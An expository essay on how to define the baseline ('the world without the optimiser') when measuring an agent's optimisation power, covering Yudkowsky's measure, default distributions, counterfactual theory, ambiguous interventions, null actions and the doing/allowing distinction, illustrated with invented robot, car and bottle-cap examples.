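# Defining the World Without the Optimiser: Baselines for Measuring an Agent's Impact

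## How optimisation is measured against a default

An optimiser is an agent or process that moves the world towards states ranked higher in some ordering. Examples include a person planning a journey and a chess program. Many writers also include natural selection, and some include a ball that rolls into a valley. Measuring how much an optimiser has changed the future requires a baseline, which is either the future that would have occurred without it or the rule that produces that future. Most formal work on optimisation takes the baseline as given, although it is often the hardest part to supply.

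The people who want to measure optimisation numerically are mainly those who study the risks of artificial intelligence. They want to discuss how strongly a system steers events without first settling what intelligence is. For years they used the phrase "optimization power" without an agreed meaning. *What is optimization power, formally?*, a 2014 question on the discussion forum LessWrong, reports that none of the index entries for the phrase in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* leads to a definition. The usual starting point is a measure that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in two 2008 essays, *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*.

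### Yudkowsky's measure

The measure takes two inputs. The first is a preference ordering, which ranks outcomes from worse to better without quantifying how much better. The second is a way to measure the size of any set of outcomes. If there are finitely many outcomes, counting those in the set is enough.

Optimisation power is calculated from the fraction of all possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the actual outcome, including the actual outcome itself. This fraction is the chance that an outcome picked uniformly at random would have done at least as well. The optimisation power, in bits, is minus the base-two logarithm of this fraction.

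Suppose there are eight possible outcomes and the optimiser brings about the second best. Two outcomes are at least as good as that one, so the fraction is 2/8, or 1/4, and the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would have scored 3 bits and the worst would have scored 0. Each extra bit halves the size of the target, so 20 bits corresponds to a target of about one in a million. (Usage varies: Dovetail's *Optimization*, a wiki page by a research group in the field, reserves "optimization power" for optimisation per unit of time, as physicists do with energy and power. Yudkowsky's figure has no clock in it.)

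Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla, which contains about 10²⁹ atoms. Almost every arrangement of those atoms yields no vehicle at all, so a working car is a very small target. Yudkowsky then considers only running vehicles and imagines rearranging just the parts of the air conditioner. The Corolla still ranks near the top, but the number of bits is lower because there are far fewer alternatives to compare it with, even though the car and its designers are the same.

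### From a count to a default probability

Counting gives every outcome equal weight, which is harmless in a toy case with eight equally likely outcomes but misleading almost everywhere else. In a 2023 *draft introduction to optimization*, the researcher Alex Altair considers three flips of a fair coin, where more heads is better. Three heads is one of eight possible sequences, so it scores 3 bits. But if the outcomes are listed by number of heads (none, one, two or three), three heads is one of four, and a plain count gives 2 bits. Using probabilities avoids this dependence on how the outcomes are listed, because three heads has a chance of 1/8 in either list.

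A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 post by Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, took the same point to an absurd extreme. If the list also included a vast number of outcomes in which the laws of physics break, each in a different way, and all of them ranked below the outcomes in which the laws hold, then by a plain count anything that leaves physics intact would score as an extremely strong optimiser. Stuart Armstrong had raised a related doubt in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), where he asked what counts as a try in a popular version of the measure, which was phrased in terms of beating "a million random tries".

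The repair is to replace the count with a default distribution, written p, which gives the probability of each outcome in the comparison world. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel write the measure this way:

OP(x) = −log₂ (the sum of p(y) over every outcome y at least as good as x)

Two bits of optimisation now means that the default probability of doing at least this well was one in four. The old count is the special case in which p is uniform.

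Yudkowsky's second essay already leaned in this direction when it described the figure as "how improbable this event is, in the absence of optimization", relative to a prior measure that describes the unoptimised probabilities. This interpretation requires much more than the recipe, which works with any way of measuring sets of outcomes. No choice of measure is false, but the probability of an outcome in the absence of optimisation is a claim about a world that did not happen, and it can be badly wrong. If nobody had designed the Corolla, most of its iron would still be ore in the ground, not randomly arranged atoms. An unoptimised world has plenty of structure, so a uniform count over arrangements of atoms describes it poorly.

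Yudkowsky also offers a second wording, in which the score measures how surprised one would be by the event if one believed that no optimisation processes were present. On this reading, highly optimised events are strong evidence of an optimiser. A commenter on the essay replied that this repeats a familiar mistake about p-values. If any optimiser present is known to exert at least 100 bits, an outcome worth 10 bits is evidence against an optimiser, even though the chance of doing at least that well by default is only 1/1024. Weighing the evidence requires the probability of the actual event both with and without an optimiser, but the score is calculated only from the hypothesis without one. The commenter is right about evidence, but the score still measures distance from the default. Others dislike the surprise reading because it makes the score depend on what the observer knows.

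Another of Altair's examples, a rocket that carries samples from a barren planet back to Earth, shows how widely the choice of default can vary. One default spreads probability evenly over the entire volume of space that contains both planets. A second treats all outcomes that release the fuel's energy as equally likely. A third includes only the orbits that have that energy and pass through the launch site. The rocket is credited with fewer bits of optimisation when the default already builds in more constraints. Altair accepts this and concludes that there is not always one objective way to measure optimisation. However, none of the three defaults describes what would have happened without the rocket, which is that the samples would have stayed on the planet.

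### What a wrong baseline costs

The size of the damage is easy to work out. Let two people agree on the outcome, the ordering and the formula, and disagree only about the baseline. On the first person's baseline, the actual outcome or a better one has probability p. On the second person's it has probability q. Their scores are −log₂ p and −log₂ q, and the first exceeds the second by

−log₂ p − (−log₂ q) = log₂(q/p) bits.

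If q is twice p, the scores differ by one bit, and if q is a thousand times p, they differ by about ten. Nothing else in the two distributions matters, so the two people can disagree widely about how probability is spread among the worse outcomes and still reach the same score. The probability that does matter is also the hardest to estimate. A large score rests on a tiny default probability, and an estimate for an event that almost never happens on its own can easily be off by a factor of a thousand. The resulting error of about ten bits is small in a score of a thousand bits but nearly all of a score of eleven.

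In an example from the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, someone builds a robot that tidies a room. The builder thinks the room would have a 1/2048 chance of being tidy without the robot, so the robot earns 11 bits by tidying it. If there is also a housemate who would have tidied the room with probability 1/2 in the robot's absence, the score depends on whether the default removes the housemate too. Removing only the robot gives a default probability of 1/2 and a score of 1 bit. Removing both returns the probability to 1/2048 and the score to 11 bits, although the robot does the same work in each case. The first calculation fits the builder's question of what the room would be like without the robot, while the second fits Yudkowsky's wording, which refers to a world with no optimisation processes at all.

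When two definite outcomes are ranked by the same ordering and scored against the same baseline, the better outcome always scores at least as high, because every outcome at least as good as the better one is also at least as good as the worse one. The baseline affects only the gap between their scores. Altair calls this gap relative optimisation. For a move from state x to state y, it is log₂(pₓ/p_y), where each p is the probability, under the baseline, of doing at least as well as that state. The algebra is the same as in the derivation above, but with two outcomes and one baseline instead of one outcome and two baselines. When actions have uncertain results, changing the baseline can change which action scores higher.

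### Actions with uncertain results

The framework that MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Optimisation Measures*, carry over from their earlier post covers that case. An agent picks an action a from a set of actions. Each action induces its own distribution over outcomes, p_a, which describes what may happen if the agent takes it. Alongside these stands the single default distribution p. The optimisation power of an action is the average score of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability under p_a:

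OP(a) = the sum over all outcomes x of p_a(x) × OP(x)

So if an action has an even chance of producing the best of eight equally likely outcomes (3 bits) or the fourth best (1 bit), its expected power is 2 bits.

One of their counterexamples, slightly extended, shows how the baseline can affect the measurement. There are three outcomes, with utilities 0, 3 and 4. Unlike an ordering, a utility function specifies how much better one outcome is than another. Action A always produces the middle outcome, while action B gives an even chance of the worst or the best. The first row below shows their case, in which all three outcomes are equally likely by default. The second row changes only the default.

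| Default probability of worst, middle, best | Power of action A | Power of action B |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.58 bits | 0.79 bits |
| 3/4, 1/8, 1/8 | 2 bits | 1.5 bits |

The two authors use the first row to show that the measure can disagree with expected utility. A has the higher expected utility, 3 against 2, but the lower score. In the second row, a different default reverses the order of the two actions, so the choice of baseline can determine which action counts as the stronger optimisation.

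The scale also has an odd zero point. With eight equally likely outcomes, an action that leaves the default distribution unchanged scores about 1.09 bits on average, though one would expect it to score zero. It scores more because a random draw usually beats at least some of the alternatives. Only the certainty of the worst outcome scores zero. The default determines the distances between outcomes on the scale, but not where the scale starts. Altair notes the same oddity and prefers to work with differences between states.

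MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel allow several readings of p. It may represent one's beliefs about the outcome if one does not act, or if one takes some default action. It may also describe the state of affairs before any optimising starts. These readings all fit the algebra equally well, but they give different baselines in the housemate example. The room is untidy before the robot starts, but has an even chance of being tidy by evening if the robot never starts.

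Recent work also separates the default from the optimiser's effect on it. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) define an optimiser as a map that takes an initial distribution p, a target value function and an amount of power, and returns a new distribution over states of the world. At zero power it returns p unchanged. One of their examples multiplies the initial probability of each state by a factor that grows exponentially with power and with the state's value, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Their definition of catastrophe concerns the limit of unbounded power and covers every initial distribution that gives all states some chance, so the choice among these distributions does not matter in that limit, though it does at any finite power. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) starts from a uniform distribution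 over an agent's policies, the rules that fix its output for every history of inputs, and uses "optimization pressure" for what allows the agent to move away from that distribution.

### A given baseline is still not enough

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel found that supplying the baseline p still leaves gaps in the theory. They wanted a measure that used utilities, since coming second of three ought to count for more when second place is almost as good as first. (The 2024 post *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* similarly criticises orderings without numbers.) They hoped for a counterpart to Claude Shannon's information theory and wrote down seven conditions for it.

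Six of the conditions are formal. The measure should be continuous. Multiplying all utilities by a positive number or adding a constant to them should not change it, because neither alters any preference. It should be zero when expected utility is the same as under the default, and it should rise strictly as expected utility rises. The score of a random mixture of two actions should be the average of their scores, weighted by their probabilities. The seventh condition is that the measure be "interesting and not weird", meaning that it should yield insights that utilities alone do not, and should not change greatly because of, for example, a terrible outcome that has no chance of occurring.

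They then proved that any measure meeting the first six conditions is still a form of expected utility. It is the expected value, under p_a, of the original utility function after a shift and a rescaling, with the shift chosen so that the default scores zero. A simple example is the gain in expected utility over the default, divided by the difference in utility between two fixed outcomes. They call the theorem "moderately strong evidence", rather than proof, that no measure can satisfy all seven conditions, because the seventh is informal and the rescaling could in principle depend on p in some cleverer way.

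Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping the condition on mixtures. Under this proposal, the optimisation in an action is the smallest disturbance of the default distribution that would achieve an equally good result, so a disturbance that brings no benefit does not count. This measure meets the other five formal conditions. Like the other measures that the two authors score against their conditions, it needs p. In an earlier post, they examined a proposal by John Wentworth that does without p, and found that its extra bits are simply extra units of expected utility. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) later defined a different quantity, the extent to which a system in a causal model behaves as if it had a goal.

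### Altair's questions

A commenter on the first 2023 post argued that finding the default distribution is "the entire problem, basically", since someone who knows that a taco is less likely to turn up in a desert than in Berkeley already knows most of what makes one task harder than another.

Altair had run into the same obstacle in 2012 while trying to put Yudkowsky's measure into mathematical form. Listing the possible states of the world looked manageable, but Altair could not see how to specify those states "in the absence of" the optimiser. Altair asked whether this meant that the matter making up the optimiser is gone, that it is still there but not acting, or that the optimiser never existed.

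Each of these baselines gives a different result for the tidying robot. Deleting its matter leaves an empty patch of floor. Leaving it in place but switched off means there is a large machine in the middle of the room, which may itself make the room untidy. If nobody had ever built it, the builder would have had several free months and might have spent some of that time on housework.

The second option requires defining a null action, the output that counts as the agent doing nothing. Standing still is a natural candidate for a robot on wheels, but it is less clear whether a robot halfway through lifting a vase does nothing by holding on or by letting go.

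Altair also asked whether the world-states include the agent. If they don't, the description is false, because real agents are made of the same matter as everything else. If they do, then "the room is tidy and the robot is in it" and "the room is tidy and there is no robot" are different states, and someone has to justify using the second in place of the first to compute a default probability.

These questions are easiest for an AI system in a box, where one can at least point to what to remove. Altair's hardest cases were evolution and a forest fire, which both move the world in a consistent direction but have no clear boundary marking what to remove.

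## Removed, idle or never built: what "without the optimiser" can mean

A tidying robot has a clear physical boundary, so it is obvious which matter to remove. But the robot can be absent in at least three ways, which match the three options in Altair's question.

Removal means that the robot's matter disappears at some time t. Everything before t stays as it actually was, and so does everything outside the robot at t, including people's beliefs and plans. An owner who was relying on the robot therefore keeps relying on it until they notice it is gone.

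Idling means that the matter stays where it is but sends no more commands to its motors. The histories part at t here too, but the comparison world keeps the robot's body, with its weight and its place on the floor. (Deciding which output amounts to no command is a difficulty of its own.)

In the never-built reading, the robot never exists, and only the history before its origin stays fixed. The actual and counterfactual histories therefore diverge months or years before t, and everyone who made, sold or relied on the robot might have spent that time differently.

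These baselines can give very different scores. In an invented example, a room has eight possible states, ranked from worst to best, and a robot leaves it in the second best. The score depends on the combined probability of the top two states in the comparison world.

| Comparison world | When the histories part | What stays fixed besides the earlier past | Chance of doing at least as well | Score |
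|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot stands idle in the doorway | This evening, when it would have started | The robot's body and the owner's plans | 1/32 | 5 bits |
| Someone took the robot away this morning, and the owner still relies on it | This morning | The owner's plans | 1/16 | 4 bits |
| The owner never bought the robot and hired a cleaner | The day of the purchase | Nothing | 1/2 | 1 bit |

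An idle robot blocks the door, so the owner is unlikely to get in and tidy. If the robot is removed, the door is clear, but the owner rarely tidies because they expect the robot to do it. The cleaner does well about half the time. A plain count of states would give 2 bits, which matches none of the rows.

Which of the three scores to use depends on the question. Someone deciding whether to switch the robot on this evening should use the 5-bit score. An insurer who wants to know what a theft this morning would have cost before the owner noticed it should use the 4-bit score. A shopper choosing between a robot and a cleaner should use the 1-bit score.

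### Holding the rest of the world still

Each row of the table depends on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. Such claims are hard to make precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) describes a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised in 1947. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" sounds true, but only if we assume that the room had oxygen, the match was dry, and so on. We cannot keep every actual fact except the one about striking, because one of those facts is that the match did not light. Goodman considered keeping only the facts that would still have held if someone had struck the match, but saw that this was circular because it relies on more counterfactuals. The same problem arises with the robot, because the tidy floor is a fact about this evening. Anyone who keeps that fact fixed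 while imagining the robot away will conclude that the robot achieved nothing.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl avoids the circle by starting from a causal model, which is a list of variables, each with an equation that calculates its value from the variables that directly affect it. To find out what would have happened if X had been x, he replaces the equation for X with the constant x, leaves every other equation alone and recalculates. He writes this operation do(X = x). *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (Pearl, 2018) describes it as a virtual intervention in which nature sets the variable and leaves intact the processes that respond to it.

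Five variables are enough for the robot:

- B is whether the owner bought it.
- H is what other arrangements the owner has made for tidying, which depends on B.
- P is whether the robot is in the house today, which also depends on B.
- C is the commands its motors receive, which depends on P.
- R is the state of the room, which depends on P, C, H and chance.

Idling is do(C = none), removal is do(P = away) and never building is do(B = no). After do(P = away), no cleaner comes, because the equation for H contains B and not P, so H keeps its actual value. After do(B = no), H changes and the cleaner comes. The cleaner is the only difference between those two worlds that affects the room, so it accounts for the whole step from 1/16 to 1/2. The step from 1/32 to 1/16 comes only from P, the variable for whether there is a machine in the doorway.

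The philosopher David Lewis worked with whole possible worlds instead of lists of variables. For him, a counterfactual is true if its conclusion holds in the nearest worlds where its supposition holds. His *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979) gives a simple recipe for suppositions about a particular time. We keep the actual past until shortly before that time, allow a brief transition into the supposed state with no needless differences, and let the actual laws of nature run from there. The transition is necessary because a robot rolling across the carpet cannot be at rest in the doorway an instant later.

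If the laws are deterministic, two worlds that obey them perfectly and are exactly alike for some stretch of time must be alike at all times. The recipe describes a world that shares our past until this afternoon and then diverges, so that world must break a law somewhere. Lewis accepts a small miracle, such as one relay in the robot's controller failing to close. The alternative is a world without miracles whose entire past differs from ours, which would make a poor baseline.

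Lewis's more general account ranks worlds by their similarity to ours. The first priority is to avoid large, widespread violations of the laws of nature, the second is to keep the region of exact match as big as possible, and the third is to avoid even small violations. This ranking counts against literal removal, because twenty kilograms of machinery vanishing at noon is a much bigger violation than a few neurons firing differently at breakfast and leading the owner to send the robot away for repair. The nearest world without a robot this afternoon is therefore probably one in which somebody took it away earlier. The person measuring has to stipulate literal deletion, which Pearl's operation readily allows if the model has a variable for the robot's presence.

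*Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* (2000) argues that Lewis's analysis often fails at one of its main aims, making later events depend on earlier ones and not the reverse. The failure arises from thermodynamically irreversible processes. It matters less for baselines than for the theory of counterfactuals, because the simple recipe stipulates that the past stays fixed. Lewis thought this recipe too inflexible for a general theory, but it works for an ordinary supposition about a particular time.

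Keeping the past fixed also rules out what Lewis calls back-tracking arguments, which he holds we set aside in ordinary counterfactual reasoning. In an example he borrows, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked for help today, Jack would refuse. The back-tracking argument is that Jim is too proud to ask after a quarrel, so if he did ask, there must have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. One could argue in the same way that the robot is reliable, so it would be idle only if the owner had switched it off, and an owner who does that intends to tidy by hand. The room would then be tidy even with the robot idle, and the robot's score would fall to almost nothing. This inference is reasonable for someone who comes home and finds the robot idle, but it is wrong for measuring what the robot did. The intervention do(C = none) blocks it by cutting the link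 between the commands and their usual causes.

### Early and late departures

Lewis's recipe keeps everything before the departure the same and lets everything after it differ. If the laws are deterministic, the two worlds would need another miracle to become exactly alike again. An early departure therefore lets more of the world change than a late one. The same holds in the causal model, where only R is downstream of C, C and R are downstream of P, and all four other variables are downstream of B.

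Much of the extra change consists of people adjusting. In the invented example they find a substitute, so the score falls as the departure moves earlier. The score could instead rise if an owner without a robot would have let clutter build up for a year. The chance of a tidy room this evening might then be 1/1000, and the robot would score about 10 bits. An early departure is also harder to estimate, because it requires forecasting a year of someone's behaviour instead of an evening's.

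The never-built reading also does not specify a date. Lewis points out that the simple recipe cannot handle suppositions such as "if kangaroos had no tails", which are not about any particular time. "If the robot had never existed" has the same problem until someone chooses where the histories diverge. If they diverge in the shop, the owner hires a cleaner. If they diverge earlier, on the assembly line, the shop sells the owner the next robot of the same model, which does the job about as well, so the living room changes far less and the score is close to zero. An earlier divergence lets more of the world change, but it does not guarantee a bigger change in the measured outcome.

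### "Absent" as an ambiguous instruction

Epidemiologists also need to say what would have happened without something, and they have argued for decades about how to do it. *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation* defines an effect as a contrast between the outcomes of two actions, so "the effect of smoking a pack a day" has no meaning without a second action to compare it with. A pack a day can cause lung cancer relative to not smoking, and prevent it relative to smoking two packs. Adding "compared with no robot" to a claim about a robot's effect doesn't fully specify the alternative, because the phrase could describe several different worlds.

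In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines describe a hypothetical case in which total cholesterol combines HDL, which prevents heart disease, and LDL, which causes it. The total is medium when one is high and the other low. With the numbers they assume, the risk of heart disease in the whole population is about 0.48. There are two ways to follow an instruction to set total cholesterol to medium, even though it sounds exact. High HDL with low LDL lowers the risk to 0.1, while low HDL with high LDL raises it to 0.8. Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation ambiguous when, as here, the value of the variable does not determine the values of the underlying causes.

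The robot's motors receive no commands in any of the three comparison worlds, so "the robot does no tidying" is true in all of them. But that description doesn't specify where the robot is or what else the owner has arranged, and the default chance is 1/32, 1/16 or 1/2 depending on those details.

Spirtes and Scheines consider having the analyst report the whole range of effects, which for the robot would be 1 to 5 bits, or simply answer "can't tell". The analyst could also put probabilities on the underlying causes. If the three readings get equal weight, the default chance averages 19/96 and the score is about 2.3 bits, whereas averaging the three scores directly gives about 3.3. Neither figure is the score for any world in the table. Spirtes and Scheines call it misleading to give a single number with no warning that others were possible, and they note that a randomised trial would produce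 exactly this. An experimenter could set up the same untidy room many times, carry the robot out half the time and compare the results, which would yield 4 bits. Leaving the robot in the doorway with its motors off instead would yield 5, and nothing in either set of data would show that the choice had mattered.

Sometimes the ambiguity is harmless. In a variant of the cholesterol case, the risk of heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, so a medium level gives a risk of 0.3 however someone brings it about. Similarly, the samples stay on their planet whether Altair's rocket is idle, removed or never built, unless someone would have sent another. But the ambiguity can be harmless for one outcome and not for another. In the same cholesterol variant, the effect on a disease that depends on HDL alone remains undetermined, and the space agency's accounts would differ a good deal across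 the three rocket cases.

The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) recommends specifying an intervention until no meaningful vagueness remains. In its example, Zeus gains 20 kilograms between the ages of 35 and 40. If he does so by exercising less, he dies of a heart attack at 49, but if he does so by eating more, he is still alive at 50. "Weight gain of 20 kg" is therefore too vague to determine what would have happened to him. A study of running need not say whether people run clockwise round the park, because experts agree that the direction makes no difference, though they might be wrong. By the same standard, a description of the robot's removal can omit the colour of the van that took it away, but must say whether the owner saw the van. The intervention need not be one that anyone could carry out, so the impossibility of making a robot vanish is not in itself an objection.

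Pearl disagrees with part of this. The epidemiologists M. A. Hernán and S. L. Taubman argued that studies of obesity and mortality leave the effect undefined, because different ways of changing a person's weight may lead to different risks of death. Pearl replies that do(obesity = x) refers to the smallest change that makes the person obese, without the side effects of any real method. It makes sense to talk about the effect of tyre pressure on how bumpy a ride is, even though nobody can change the pressure of a gas without changing its volume, temperature or amount. But Pearl grants that an instruction such as "paint the wall red or blue" produces a range of values rather than a single one.

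Pearl's defence works for the robot once someone has picked a variable. In the five-variable model, do(P = away) has a single result, whether a repairman or a burglar took the robot. But "without the robot" amounts to an instruction to change C or P or B without specifying which, so it is much more like "red or blue" than like tyre pressure. The phrase therefore remains ambiguous on Pearl's account as well as on the epidemiologists'.

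### The bottle cap

These distinctions help with a well-known counterexample from Daniel Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, which he credits to Abram Demski. Filan considers definitions on which a system optimises a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than if the system "didn't exist, or were doing some other random thing". A cap on a bottle of water seems to qualify, because without it the water would evaporate, or spill when someone knocked the bottle over. Filan thinks it is wrong to call the cap an optimiser, because it is a rigid object and the optimiser was whoever designed it.

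Suppose an uncapped bottle has a 1/64 chance of still being full after a week, and a capped one is almost certain to be. The cap scores 6 bits if we compare the capped bottle with the same bottle after the cap is removed. It scores about zero if we compare it with a bottle whose cap is idle, because a cap has no commands to stop and so idling changes nothing. It also scores about zero if we compare it with a world where this cap was never made, because the bottling machine would have fitted the next one.

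The formula for changing baselines, applied to removal and idling, separates what a thing does from what its mere presence does:

score against removal = score against idling + log₂(chance with the thing idle / chance with the thing removed)

For the robot this is 5 + log₂((1/32)/(1/16)) = 5 − 1 = 4 bits. Its work adds 5 bits and its body in the doorway subtracts one. For the cap it is 0 + 6, so the cap's whole contribution comes from its presence. The same is true of a wall, or of a rock that dams a stream. Someone who wants only activity to count as optimisation can therefore measure against idling, where passive objects score zero.

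Comparing an optimiser with an idle version of itself can also miss one that currently has nothing to do. A commenter on Filan's essay imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, determined to stay on its bottle. Left alone, it would score no more against idling than an ordinary cap. The difference would appear only when somebody tried to open the bottle. *The ground of optimization* defines an optimising system as one that moves from a broad range of starting states into a much smaller set of target states, even when something disturbs it along the way. An ordinary capped bottle doesn't meet this definition, because it only stays in the state it is already in, and a water molecule that gets outside has no tendency to go back.

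Filan's other example, Filan's own liver, is harder to handle because the liver is active. If it vanished or stopped working, Filan would die and stop earning money. Removal and idling therefore both give the liver a high score for optimising Filan's bank balance, though it is not doing so. The mistake lies in the choice of quantity to measure, so changing the definition of absence does not correct it. Filan concluded that a good definition should refer to a system's internal workings, just as we recognise gradient ascent as optimisation because each step improves the objective a little. In a later review of the essay, Filan knew of no definition that did this.

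## What counts as doing nothing

To measure an agent against an idle version of itself, we have to choose its null action. If the agent is a program with a known output channel, the set of signals through which it affects everything else, we can list the signals and pick one. Formal work usually assumes that one of them is already labelled as the null action. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of attempts to design AI that changes the world as little as possible, includes a do-nothing action ∅ in the agent's set of actions and suggests an empty string as an example. Labelling an action ∅ does not specify what the machine that receives it will do.

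Suppose a robot arm is halfway through lifting a vase onto a shelf. Zero current lets the arm sag, and the vase falls. Holding position keeps the vase in mid-air for as long as the motors draw power. Repeating the last command drives the vase up past the shelf and into the ceiling. A safe shutdown lowers the vase to the table and then cuts the power, which takes several seconds of competent control. The effect of an empty string depends on how the motor controller was designed. Some controllers carry on with the last command until a new one arrives, and others stop after a period without one.

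### The relabelling argument

One reply to Altair's 2012 question defined an agent as a function or program with a range, and treated the range as the agent's set of options. Nothing in the program or its range identifies one of those options as doing nothing, so someone has to choose which one counts.

Suppose the arm takes two-bit commands: 00 holds position, 01 raises the arm, 10 lowers it and 11 opens the gripper. An engineer rewires the arm to read every bit inverted, so that 11 now holds position and 00 opens the gripper. The engineer also adds a line to the program that inverts every bit before sending it. The two changes cancel out, so the arm moves as before for every input to the program. But anyone who takes 00 as the null action in both cases will compare the original arm with one that holds the vase, and the rewired arm with one that drops it. If the vase has an even chance of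 surviving the day in a motionless gripper and a 1/32 chance of surviving the fall, then keeping it intact scores 1 bit before the rewiring and 5 bits after it.

The same construction works for any reshuffling σ of the outputs. The new agent sends σ(a) wherever the old one sent a, and the new machinery responds to σ(a) as the old machinery responded to a. Every event beyond the wire stays the same. So a sensible rule that picks output n as the null for the old system has to pick σ(n) for the new one. A rule that depends only on the set of outputs cannot do this, because the set is the same for both systems.

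Reshuffling the labels doesn't change the effect of repeating the last command, because that command gets a new label too. Averaging equally over all the outputs is also unaffected, though it is a different kind of baseline. But if the last command raised an arm, repeating it keeps the arm rising, and few people would call that doing nothing. To find a signal that leaves things as they are, we have to look at how the machinery responds to each signal.

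When an agent's outputs are voltages or currents, zero is special however anyone labels it, because it delivers no energy. Its effects can still be large. In a train's air brakes, pressure in a pipe holds the brakes off, so losing the pressure stops the train. A drone with no current in its motors falls.

### A moving car

Even when the signal is a number, what zero means depends on which quantity the number represents. For a car travelling at 20 metres per second, zero means constant speed if the program commands acceleration, coasting if it commands the throttle, and braking to a stop if it commands a target speed.

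Now suppose a stationary van is 100 metres ahead in the same lane, and the program steers round it safely. The table compares this with the three kinds of zero, each with the wheels kept straight. It assumes that coasting slows the car by 1 metre per second every second and that braking slows it by 5. The probabilities are invented, and they account for the chance that the van drives off in time and, in the last row, that a driver behind reacts too late.

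| Quantity set to zero | What the car does | Chance of no collision | Score for steering round the van |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | Reaches the van after 5 seconds, at 20 m/s | 1/64 | 6 bits |
| Throttle | Reaches the van after about 6 seconds, at 14 m/s | 1/32 | 5 bits |
| Speed | Stops after 4 seconds, 60 metres short of the van | 15/16 | 0.1 bits |

The program steers the same way in every row. It gets almost no credit in the last one because the default there, braking, is already a good response to a van in the road, so steering improves little on it. If the road ahead were empty and a lorry were close behind, braking would be the most dangerous of the three defaults, and the program would get more credit for doing better.

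Steering has a zero of its own. Naiff and Goel pass on the example of a self-driving car that is about to enter a bend and will crash if it does nothing. This assumes that doing nothing leaves the wheels straight. If the car is already halfway round, repeating the last steering angle keeps it on the road until the bend ends, while straightening the wheels takes it off at once. They expect the same trouble with any task that needs an unbroken series of actions and where a sudden interruption does harm. (How long the comparison car goes on sending the null action is a further choice.)

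In the 2012 discussion, Altair thought random outputs were too destructive to serve as the default, because they would make a car jerk about and hit things, whereas a car with no capability would sit still. A commenter replied that a car directed by zero intelligence is one whose controls somebody is fiddling with blindly, not a stationary one.

Altair's description fits a parked car with the handbrake on, where zero acceleration, zero throttle and zero speed all lead to the same future, but not a car on a motorway, which keeps moving for some time after the commands stop. The commenter had changed the question from what happens without commands to what happens with commands chosen without skill. Both questions are reasonable, but "zero" means no output in the first and no ability in the second. The commenter also pointed out that most outputs of a stupid program do little harm unless someone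 has connected it to a machine built to have large effects, such as a bulldozer. That fits the relabelling argument, since the danger comes from what the program is connected to.

### Keeping still as a standard for people

Moral philosophers have had the same difficulty with human beings, for whom the obvious null action is to keep still. In 1780 Jeremy Bentham defined negative acts as those that consist in "keeping at rest". In his lectures *Morality and Consequences* (1980), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett points out that Bentham did not stick to this definition, because he also counted not paying a debt as a negative act, whether or not the debtor is at rest when the payment is due.

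Stillness is also a poor standard for judging whether an act is good. In *Good and bad actions*, Norcross (1997) argues that consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, has no satisfactory account of what makes an act good. On one popular account, an act is good if the world would have been worse without it. Norcross points out that this depends on what the agent would have done instead. In one of his cases, ten people are trapped in a burning building. Someone brings out nine, one at a time and at considerable risk, then stops, exhausted, although a tenth trip was possible. The rescue is good compared with standing outside but bad compared with saving all ten.

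If standing still were the standard, saving even one person out of ten would count as good, which some people might accept. The standard is harder to accept when standing still would be disastrous. Suppose a driver who froze at the wheel would hit a queue of people at a bus stop. Swerving into a single cyclist would count as good because it is better than freezing, even if braking would have hurt nobody.

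Norcross concludes that an act can only be better or worse than particular alternatives available to the agent. He thinks that when people call an act good without naming an alternative, the context of the conversation supplies one. Critics complain that he gives no general rule for which one it supplies. People can often manage without such a rule because they can ask each other what they meant, but a formal measure has to specify the alternative.

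In *Some Acts Really Harm*, Eggleston defends the standard account, on which an act can harm someone outright, not only by comparison with a chosen alternative. Norcross replies in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance* that a speaker would still need to know what would have happened if the agent had not used their agency, and that not using their agency could mean either being inactive or being absent from the scene.

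These are the idle and removed baselines again, and they can give different results for people as they do for robots. In *Negation and Abstention*, Bennett imagines a fool who sets a vehicle rolling towards a cliff only because he sees a bystander there. The vehicle would still have gone over the edge if the bystander had been present but inactive, but it would never have moved if the bystander had been somewhere else.

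### Most ways the agent could have moved

Bennett wanted a distinction between making something happen and allowing it to happen that relied on neither inactivity nor wording. In *Positive and Negative Relevance* (1983), he imagines a sceptic who invents the verb "to ose", meaning "not to close". A crossing keeper who leaves the gate open has then osed it, so an apparent omission is described as a deed. This is the relabelling argument applied to verbs, and Bennett responds by examining the movements of the body instead of the words.

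Jonathan Bennett uses two stories about a vehicle on a slope above a cliff. In Push, the vehicle is standing still until the agent pushes it. In Stayback, it is already rolling, and the agent could stop it by putting a rock in its path but does not. The vehicle is destroyed in both. In Push, only a tiny share of the ways the agent could have moved would have led to the vehicle's destruction, so the agent made it happen. In Stayback, almost all of the agent's possible movements would have led to it, so the agent allowed it.

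Bennett looks for the weakest fact about the agent's conduct that completes a causal explanation of the result. A fact is negative if nearly every possible movement would have made it true, and positive if very few would have. "The agent did not interpose the rock" is negative, and "the agent pushed the vehicle" is positive. *Positive/Negative* (1995), the chapter of his book *The Act Itself* that gives the later version, describes a negative fact as a highly uninformative one. The agent in Stayback may spend the whole time making a daisy chain and still count as doing nothing about the vehicle.

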